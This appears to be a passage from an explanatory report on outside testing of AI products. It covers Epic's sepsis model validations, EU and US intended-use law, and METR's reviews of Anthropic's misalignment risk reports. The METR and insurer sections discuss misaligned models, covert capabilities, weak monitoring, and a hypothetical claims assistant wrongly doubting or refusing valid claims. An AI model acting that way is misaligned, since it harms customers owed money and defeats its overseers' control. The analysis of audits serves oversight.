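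Evolv now describes its outside tests more carefully. Its current list separates the Metrix NDT test, which Evolv commissioned, from work by the Transportation Security Administration, a Department of Homeland Security laboratory and the National Safe Skies Alliance, an airport security group. The NCS4 test is not on the list. Evolv shares the Metrix report under a non-disclosure agreement, but "authorized entities" can request the laboratory's and the alliance's reports directly from the testers. A school district that qualifies could read those reports and check whether the tests included a backpack containing a laptop and a knife.

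## A sepsis model tested at a buyer's hospital

More than half of American hospitals and health systems keep patient records in software from Epic Systems. The software can also run a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in hospital have sepsis, and early treatment saves lives, so hundreds of hospitals switched the model on. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's patients and reported in 2021 that its performance was far below Epic's figures.

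This was a second-party assessment because the university's hospital uses Epic's software. It was also an external validation because Epic had built the model on other hospitals' data. Epic had no say in what to measure or publish, unlike Evolv in its stadium test.

### How a score becomes an alert

Epic built the original model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts from a patient's record. One of those facts is whether the patient is receiving antibiotics, and including it later caused trouble.

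The model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and the software alerts staff if the score reaches a threshold. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and each hospital chose its own. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms, as a higher sensitivity setting does on an Evolv scanner. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Michigan's hospital operations committee chose 6.

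### The Michigan results

The 2021 study covered 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (6.6%) of those stays. At a threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts on 18% of all patients.

The researchers also calculated the model's AUC ("area under the curve"), which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. News reports often wrongly describe an AUC of 0.63 as meaning that the model was right about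 63% of patients.

Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened. Hospitals bill differently, and clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and left out scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. A hospital that saw only "0.76 to 0.83" could not have noticed the difference in definitions.

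### How many alerts are right

When a nurse receives an alert, the chance that the patient has or will develop sepsis depends on the model's sensitivity, its specificity, and how common sepsis is in the hospital. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag.

**Share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × share with sepsis) ÷ (sensitivity × share with sepsis + (1 − specificity) × share without sepsis)**

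*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83% at Michigan. The table applies these figures to 10,000 hospital stays at Michigan and at a hospital where only 0.9% of patients have sepsis, the share at two small hospitals in a later Massachusetts study.

| | Michigan (6.6% with sepsis) | Hospital with fewer cases (0.9%) |
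|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 660 | 90 |
| Correct alerts (33% of them) | 218 | 30 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,340 | 9,910 |
| False alerts (17% of them) | 1,588 | 1,685 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 12% | 1.7% |

At Michigan, staff would have to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. At the second hospital they would have to check about 58, although the model is equally sensitive and specific at both. For 12% of flagged patients to have sepsis there, as at Michigan, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 17% of patients without sepsis to about 2%.

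The second column is not a forecast, because real hospitals differ in more than the number of cases. For example, a small hospital's patients may be easier to sort, which would raise the model's specificity.

### Epic's reply

Epic said that the researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wanted to catch more possible cases. It argued that doctors and nurses on ordinary wards would need a higher threshold, and that each health system had to tune the model before using it. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* also reports Epic's claim that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

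Epic was right that a hospital has to choose its own threshold, but 6 was within Epic's recommended range. Changing the threshold also can't improve a poor AUC, because AUC measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds. Flagging the 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time would have been a real benefit. However, the model raised alerts in nearly 7,000 hospital stays, so staff would have had to check about 38 patients to find each of them.

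Higher thresholds also delay the alerts. Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues (2023) found in *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* that thresholds of 8 to 10 reduced false alarms, but clinicians had typically ordered antibiotics or a blood culture 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the threshold. Epic responded that the study also found its model the most accurate of the scoring systems compared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*. A model can be the most accurate and still not help doctors much if its alerts come after they have started treatment.

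### Different hospitals, different results

One hospital's results might have been unusual, so researchers from Michigan, Oregon and Washington University compared the model at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several health conditions at once, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

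Patel and colleagues obtained the figures for each of the nine hospitals. At the two where about 12% of patients had sepsis, the AUC was 0.54 and 0.56, barely better than chance. At the two where 4% to 5% had it, the AUC was 0.72. The pattern was not perfect, since one hospital with 8.2% reached 0.70. None of the hospitals reached even the low end of Epic's range.

The model also performed poorly in the emergency departments of two county hospitals. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, found that it caught 14.7% of cases within six hours and that 7.6% of its alerts were right. A hospital therefore couldn't safely assume that Epic's or Michigan's results would apply to its own patients.

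### Predictions made before clinicians acted

A validation can overstate a model's usefulness by counting predictions that came too late to help. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order is an input to the model, and the model's score passes the threshold at 12:20. At 1:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An ordinary validation would count this as a warning 40 minutes before sepsis, even though the doctor had suspected it 20 minutes before the score passed the threshold.

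Kamran and colleagues tested for this in 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital. When they counted every prediction up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87. When they counted only predictions from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, it fell to 0.62. When they counted only predictions from before the first sign that clinicians had acted, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The model flagged only 20% of sepsis cases before clinicians acted, and 5% of its alerts were right.

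The fall may be partly due to how little the record contains so early in a stay. But in about 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had acted before the patient met the criteria, so the ordinary test gave the model credit for a great deal of information clinicians had supplied.

Epic replied that other hospitals had published better outcomes with the same model. It cited 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Outcomes are fair evidence to cite, because patients benefit from earlier treatment rather than from a high AUC. However, the 44% comes from a study that compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) warn in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that the study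 relied on billing codes and that staff may have started to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alert saved nobody.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of a single weighted sum, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients' data. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

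*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. Andrew Wong also led the 2021 study. The team examined 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had retrained the model on its own data. To make the sites comparable, the team set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

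| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms among patients without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of alerts that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. Its AUC was 0.82 at Michigan and within or above Epic's reported range of 0.83 to 0.86 at the other sites. MetroHealth, a public hospital in Cleveland, had less than half as much sepsis as Michigan, but a larger share of its alerts were correct because the model raised far fewer false alarms there. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 might catch far fewer than 60% of its cases.

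The analysis also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic says the model is unreliable for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases, not 60%.

Dutta and colleagues ran the new version at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, without showing its scores to anyone. They compared the same scores, from 198,494 encounters in 2024, with each of three common definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. Medicare's definition gave the highest AUC but the fewest cases, so a smaller share of alerts was correct than under the definition Epic had used to build the model. Even at the highest thresholds, no more than half of the alerts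 were correct.

The new version seems to depend less on what clinicians have already done. At the four health systems, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis. Dutta and colleagues also report no significant decline, though under the definition Epic used, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test.

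The model's measured accuracy still depends heavily on how its predictions are counted. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local retraining at three hospitals around Boston. When they used the highest score from each stay, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they checked each hour's prediction against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences on a shift, though its results depend on the time window the researchers choose.

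These studies are good evidence that the new version is better than the old one, but none shows that it saves lives, and most alerts in every study were false.

### Intended use in American medical law

A medical regulator reviews a device for the use its maker states, which may be limited to certain patients at a certain stage of care. In April 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a rival sepsis tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, for hospital patients whose clinicians suspected sepsis and had ordered a blood culture. A hospital that used it to screen every arriving patient would be going beyond that use, and the evidence the FDA reviewed might not apply.

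Epic's original model spread to hundreds of hospitals without such a review. Since 2016, American law has excluded some software from the definition of a medical device, depending on what the software is for, and slides from the FDA list the categories. One of them is clinical decision support, meaning software that helps clinicians decide. CITI Program, which trains researchers, sets out the four criteria that such software must meet:

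- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals or patterns.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as patient records and accepted clinical references.
- It supports a clinician's decision instead of driving it.
- It lets the clinician understand the reasons for a recommendation.

Epic's model easily meets the second criterion, but it's harder to say whether it meets the last two. A sepsis alert calls for quick action, and a clinician can't easily check how dozens of facts produced a score of 37. Epic says its customers have "complete transparency" into the model, while the Michigan researchers raised concerns about its opacity.

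In 2022, FDA guidance listed software that detects sepsis and alerts clinicians as an example of a device. The guidance was not binding, and the FDA doesn't appear to have taken action against Epic. New guidance replaced it in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA will now tolerate software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided it meets the other criteria. But according to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, vendors whose software issues time-critical directives or hides its logic should still expect the FDA to oversee them as device makers. A hospital should therefore ask Epic whether the FDA has reviewed the version it would use and, if so, for what use.

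### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also ties assessment to a stated use. It defines an AI system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider (the Act's word for the vendor) intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents count as evidence of that purpose, so a vendor can't describe a narrow use in the manual and advertise a broad one.

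The Act imposes its main requirements on "high-risk" systems, but it requires an outside assessor for only some of them. That assessor is a "notified body", a firm that a national authority has approved.

| High-risk system | Outside body | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Medical software that already needs one under EU device law | Required | 2 August 2028 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | Required unless the provider fully applies recognised standards | 2 December 2027 |
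| Hiring tools and most other listed uses | Not required: the provider assesses itself | 2 December 2027 |

The Act originally set these dates at least a year earlier, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. A sepsis model would normally fall in the first row, since EU device law generally requires an outside body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A vendor of hiring software like Workday's could meet the Act's requirements without an outside assessment.

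A buyer that changes a model's purpose may take over the vendor's duties. Suppose a hospital buys a sepsis model whose stated purpose is to prompt doctors to examine adult patients, then uses the scores to decide who gets an intensive care bed. The outside body assessed the model only for the first purpose. Under Article 25, if this change takes the model outside the assessed purpose, the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must document the model, manage its risks and put it through a new assessment. A buyer that puts an ordinary AI system to a high-risk use also becomes the provider. The original vendor must generally cooperate, but it may refuse to hand over documents if it had clearly ruled out changing its ordinary system into a high-risk one.

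A hospital that uses the system for its stated purpose must still follow the instructions, monitor the system and, as far as it controls the input data, make sure they are relevant and representative. But the Act doesn't require the outside body to measure how many alerts would be correct at that hospital.

### Testing at a small hospital

Researchers now largely agree that each hospital should test a model itself. Patel and colleagues say that hospitals should at least run a model silently before using it, budget for a full local validation and continued monitoring, and consider retraining it on their own patients. Wong and colleagues add that hospitals should plan how staff will handle false alerts and suppress repeated ones. Suppression needs its own test because an early false alert could mute a later, useful one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours, the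 hour-by-hour AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

Epic recommends retraining the new version on at least 35,000 encounters, which is a lot for a small hospital. The two small hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 11,215 encounters between them in five and a half months. At that rate, one such hospital would need almost three years to collect enough. These two could share a model with the rest of their health system, but an independent hospital doesn't have that option.

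Having few cases also makes the results imprecise. Those two hospitals had 102 sepsis cases between them, or about 50 each. If a model caught 30 of 50 cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 73%. A small hospital also needs someone who can extract the scores, apply a definition of sepsis to the records and check a sample by hand. None of these studies reports what that work cost, and Michigan and Mass General Brigham had research teams to do it. The hospitals where the original model seemed to work best, those with less sepsis and fewer very sick patients, may be the least able to confirm it.

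A smaller test can still answer the most urgent question, which is whether staff could cope with the alerts. During a silent run, a nurse could review the records of 100 patients who would have triggered an alert, which would take 25 hours at 15 minutes each. If 12 of the 100 had sepsis, the true share of correct alerts would probably be between 7% and 20%, which is precise enough to decide. The nurse should also check the known sepsis cases from the same months, because reviewing only the alerts can't reveal the patients the model missed. In both checks, the nurse should not count an alert as a success if the doctor had already ordered treatment.

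Several small hospitals could also agree on one definition of sepsis and pool their results, as long as each still reported its own figures separately. Epic could help by publishing results for hospitals of similar size. Some buyers of generative AI products already help design the tests. A hospital testing a sepsis model has an easier task because patient records usually show within days whether an alert was right.

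## Outside reviews of frontier AI developers

An insurer could test a claims assistant on its own old claims, much as hospitals tested Epic's model on their own patients. But it could not learn from that test how the underlying model's developer trained it, or what had gone wrong inside that company. A few developers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones, now let outsiders examine some of this. These outsiders mostly assess whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, while buyers are usually concerned with smaller, more likely problems.

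### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The non-profit METR reviews AI developers, including Anthropic, which publishes reports on the risks of its Claude models. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines one section of the August 2026 report. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that, as of 15 July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, and METR had to decide whether it agreed.

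Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on two models, Mythos 5 and "Model 2". Model 2 was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, and only Anthropic's staff could use it. The report does not cover Claude Opus 5 because that model came out after the July cutoff.

Anthropic based its case on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Several others concern how likely the models are to be misaligned, in ways Anthropic does or doesn't know about, and others concern whether its safeguards would stop the harm. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, but this was not a third-party review.

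METR's reviewers worked only from the internal version of this report, which included material that Anthropic withheld from the public. They call their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the argument held together and whether the evidence was good enough, but they had no independent way to discover a problem that Anthropic had left out. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that none of these altered a conclusion.

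Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

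A buyer who read only the accurate summary "METR agrees that the risk is low" would miss most of what METR found. METR's agreement depends most on the first of Anthropic's eight claims, which is about capabilities. That claim is also the most likely to stop being true, because Anthropic keeps building more capable models. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. If Anthropic's methods would not detect a higher risk, next year's report could look much like this one even if the risk had risen.

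METR had reached a similar split verdict once before. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of people who used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing response as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the survey alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a whole field.

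### More access and more redactions

METR's access has varied considerably. For METR's first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the redacted and unredacted drafts along with other internal material. In early 2026 METR ran a wider one-month pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot examined AI agents that the companies use internally and that might start operating outside their control. The lightweight review of October 2026 therefore gave METR less access than before, though METR had agreed to it before Anthropic offered better terms.

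On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

Three weeks later, METR published two documents from a review with much deeper access. The first, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence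 had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The second document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), revisits the August report. The table compares it with the two reviews described above.

| | May 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
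| Risk under review | Automated research | Misaligned models | Automated research |
| What METR saw | The report and some non-public material | The internal report only | The internal report and extensive non-public data |
| METR on the risk | Very low | Low | Low |
| Main objection | The evidence did not support the conclusion | The methods could not confidently rule out misalignment | The models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

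Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, when it held a veto, but a great deal from the November assessment, when it had given the veto up. The most likely explanation is that the October reviewers had read one report and knew little that was confidential, while the November reviewers had an employee's access and knew much more. Deeper access should make METR's conclusions more reliable, but it also leaves the public with less of the reasoning to check. This matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure what to make of it. Experts outside the arrangement might interpret that evidence differently, but they can't see it.

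### METR's money and its friends

METR raises donations and has said in past reports that it accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some have given it free model access and computing credits. It therefore has no fees to lose, unlike an assessor paid by the vendor, but it could lose the access it needs for this kind of work.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some staff of AI developers. Gyges concludes that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic, arguing that it has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also argues that an accountant with comparable personal ties would probably have to step aside.

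Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto over publication, but most of the criticism still applies. Six people can't watch everything at a large company, and Anthropic let them in voluntarily. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot ask its supervisors to leave, so the comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. Still, METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" while Anthropic could have blocked publication, which suggests that METR was not mainly trying to please the company. METR has also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews in the table. This could mean that the risk really was low or that METR is reluctant to go further, and the reviews alone are not enough to tell which.

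Other evaluators have a more ordinary conflict of interest. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Its criteria for independence are that evaluators hold no equity in the company they examine and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets the second criterion depends on how much the contract is worth to it, which may be little given Accenture's size.

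### Why outsiders need private evidence

Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders can rarely tell from public information and public versions of products exactly how a developer ran its tests, whether the results apply elsewhere, or whether somebody softened a bad finding before publication. METR's October review is a fair example of the last problem, since the reviewers thought less of one safeguard after reading nonpublic material.

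Anthropic keeps some of its evidence private because it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious people. Its solution, like that of Brundage and colleagues, is to let a few trusted outsiders see this evidence and publish their conclusions. Financial auditors already work this way. Brundage and colleagues suggest that, depending on the audit, auditors might see the model's internals, its training records, the company's safety decisions and how the company divides its computing power. They might also interview staff. The most sensitive files could stay on the company's premises, where only some of the auditors would read them under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

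In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who writes about AI risk, doubts that there is much to audit yet. Financial auditors check standardised statements against settled rules, but Cotra points out that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that somebody could cleanly verify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. She concludes that the evidence itself has to be open, because researchers can't develop standards from judgements whose basis they can't see.

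Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, think transparency alone is not enough, because many important details should stay confidential and need an expert to interpret them. Each position seems right for a different purpose. A competent reviewer with private access is much better than a press release for deciding whether to trust one company this autumn. But outsiders working out how anybody should assess such companies in five years largely can't use the redacted evidence from METR's November assessment. For now, METR judges Anthropic's argument by METR's own standards of good reasoning, and another expert reviewer could apply stricter or looser ones.

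### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for telling readers how much confidence an audit deserves. It has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor can speak to | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information the company provides | Mainly the properties of one system | The best current practice, recommended for frontier AI generally |
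| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in a system | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | The company's systems, processes and risks, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to check the company's honesty as well as its evidence | Can rule out any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

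A developer determined to mislead the auditor might succeed at any audit level that is possible today. Audits are still useful, because most bad safety arguments probably come from overconfidence and haste, which a good reviewer can spot in an honest document.

METR did not assign levels to its reviews. The October review would have to rank near the bottom of the scale because it relied entirely on something Anthropic wrote, although it considered company-wide practices. The November assessment looks closer to AAL-2.

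How long an audit takes and how long its findings stay true matter as well as access. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks" as a company changes its models and the software around them. METR published its October review 97 days after the date it applied to. Brundage and colleagues propose three kinds of work on different schedules. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving matters such as governance in depth, carry out an extra review after a major release or serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse when one of them stopped being true. For example, a finding that rested on limited capabilities would lapse when the developer finished a substantially stronger model.

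The paper has more than forty authors, including staff of METR and AIUC, so some of them work for organisations that would do the audits it recommends. Authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim in the paper.

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 technical report, which gives the developers' own account, describes a more modest role for outsiders, who check a company's safety claims and add to its methods and expertise. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, and to change the scope when they find something unexpected. These auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, while an assessment that starts from the company's claims may miss subjects the company has made no claims about. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors before publication, provided it can't influence the conclusions.

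### A claims assistant built on a reviewed model

Suppose the insurer's vendor builds its claims assistant on a Claude model and includes METR's October review in the sales documents. The insurer should first ask which model the assistant uses. If it is Opus 5, neither the August risk report nor METR's review covers it. If it is Mythos 5, the review covers the model as it was in July.

METR's conclusion is about catastrophic risk, but the insurer also needs to know about smaller failures. If the assistant handled 50,000 claims a year and wrongly refused 1% of them, 500 customers would go without money the insurer owed them, and METR could still be right that the risk of catastrophe was low. METR's reason for agreeing doesn't help the insurer much either, because a model can pay the same claim twice without the extraordinary abilities it might need to cause a catastrophe in secret.

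Most of Anthropic's argument also concerns what its models might do inside Anthropic, where they have access to the company's code and research. Only one sub-claim addresses customers' use, and it holds that catastrophic harm is unlikely there compared with internal use. That is a sensible way to rank catastrophic risks, but it doesn't cover ordinary losses, which are much more likely to happen at a customer's company than at Anthropic.

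The insurer's setup adds a further difficulty because some misalignment appears only in certain situations. Anthropic calls this "context-dependent" and admits that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Anthropic's testers probably never created a situation that combined the vendor's instructions, the payment tool, the medical files and the angry customers. If the vendor tells the assistant to keep payouts down, for instance, the model might start finding reasons to doubt valid claims. METR had no access to the vendor's instructions and no reason to look for them.

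Even so, an insurer with an hour to spare could learn from the risk report and the review whether the developer admits its mistakes and what kind it makes. In the August report Anthropic described several failures of its own, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists one in which unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. The insurer intends to give an agent access to a payment system, so it might ask how its vendor would notice the same mistake. It could also ask whether the vendor reads developers' reports and outside reviews, and what it does when one describes a new kind of misbehaviour in the model.

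### The accord, the states and Congress

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on 29 September 2026, Anthropic and other signatories publicly pledged to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in "external auditors or evaluators" to assess whether those controls work. The developers' own staff are then to deal with the risks that emerge, and an independent committee of the board is to oversee the findings and the response.

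This roughly limits the reviews to the developer's safeguards. But, as Desai complains, it doesn't define a qualified or independent assessor or set any rule on conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different reviews. One might give six specialists the same access as an employee for months, while the other might pay a consultancy that had helped write its safety policies to spend a week reading them.

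Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, independent checks on the assessors' quality and, where appropriate, accreditation. Her audit firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments, so strict rules of this kind would bring it business, and they might shut out a small non-profit. Her diagnosis is still fair, and Gyges, who has nothing to sell Anthropic, comes to a similar one from the opposite direction. Desai also concedes that audit firms aren't automatically qualified. She thinks neither technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, nor assurance professionals, who understand controls and evidence, can assess everything alone.

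State law goes less far than the accord in one respect. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to hire outside evaluators, so a developer could comply by disclosing that it used none. Nor does it include a test of independence like the one in New York City's law on hiring tools. New York State's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar disclosure-based approach.

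Congress has several proposals to consider, including the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026 that Representative Jay Obernolte published. The draft has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection, and a section on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that works with developers on testing models.

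Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a variation on another bill, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The Next Web reported that month that evaluators would not need a licence under Anthropic's version, so it would not settle Desai's question of who qualifies. It would also override significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz was not sure that passing it would be better than passing nothing. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the wording on state law.

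Buyers could require audits sooner than Congress does. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their own purchasing rules, with the strictest ones for health and defence. A government department that buys a lot of AI can insist on a specific level of assurance, a reviewer it has approved and the unredacted report. Most private buyers have far less leverage over a frontier developer, though they may have some over the smaller company that sold them the product.

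That smaller company is largely absent from this debate. The accord is with some of the world's largest developers, and SB 53's heavier duties also fall on large ones. Desai warns that assessments will leave gaps across the market if they become too expensive for small firms to take part. The vendor of a claims assistant could easily fall into one of those gaps. The model underneath its product would have been extensively reviewed, but nobody from outside would have examined the instructions, tools and data the vendor added.

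## Tests designed around the buyer's use

In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to pair organisations that used generative AI with firms that specialise in testing it. The testers examined finished applications, which reviews of frontier developers leave out.

### Seventeen applications and their testers

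AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations, called "deployers", with 16 testing firms. The organisers accepted only applications that were live or intended to go live. Testers had to examine the whole application, not just its model, and run technical tests instead of checking procedures. They could not belong to the organisation that built or used the application.

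Several of the deployers in the foundation's *Case Study Compendium* were in fact vendors. Their testers could examine the product's intended use, but not necessarily a particular buyer's settings, data or staff.

Deployers usually named the risks, and testers turned them into measures. Most deployers cared about accuracy and robustness, compliance with their industry's rules, and harmful content. Testers mostly built test data for the particular use. They rarely used ready-made benchmark questions, except to look for harmful content in applications for outside users.

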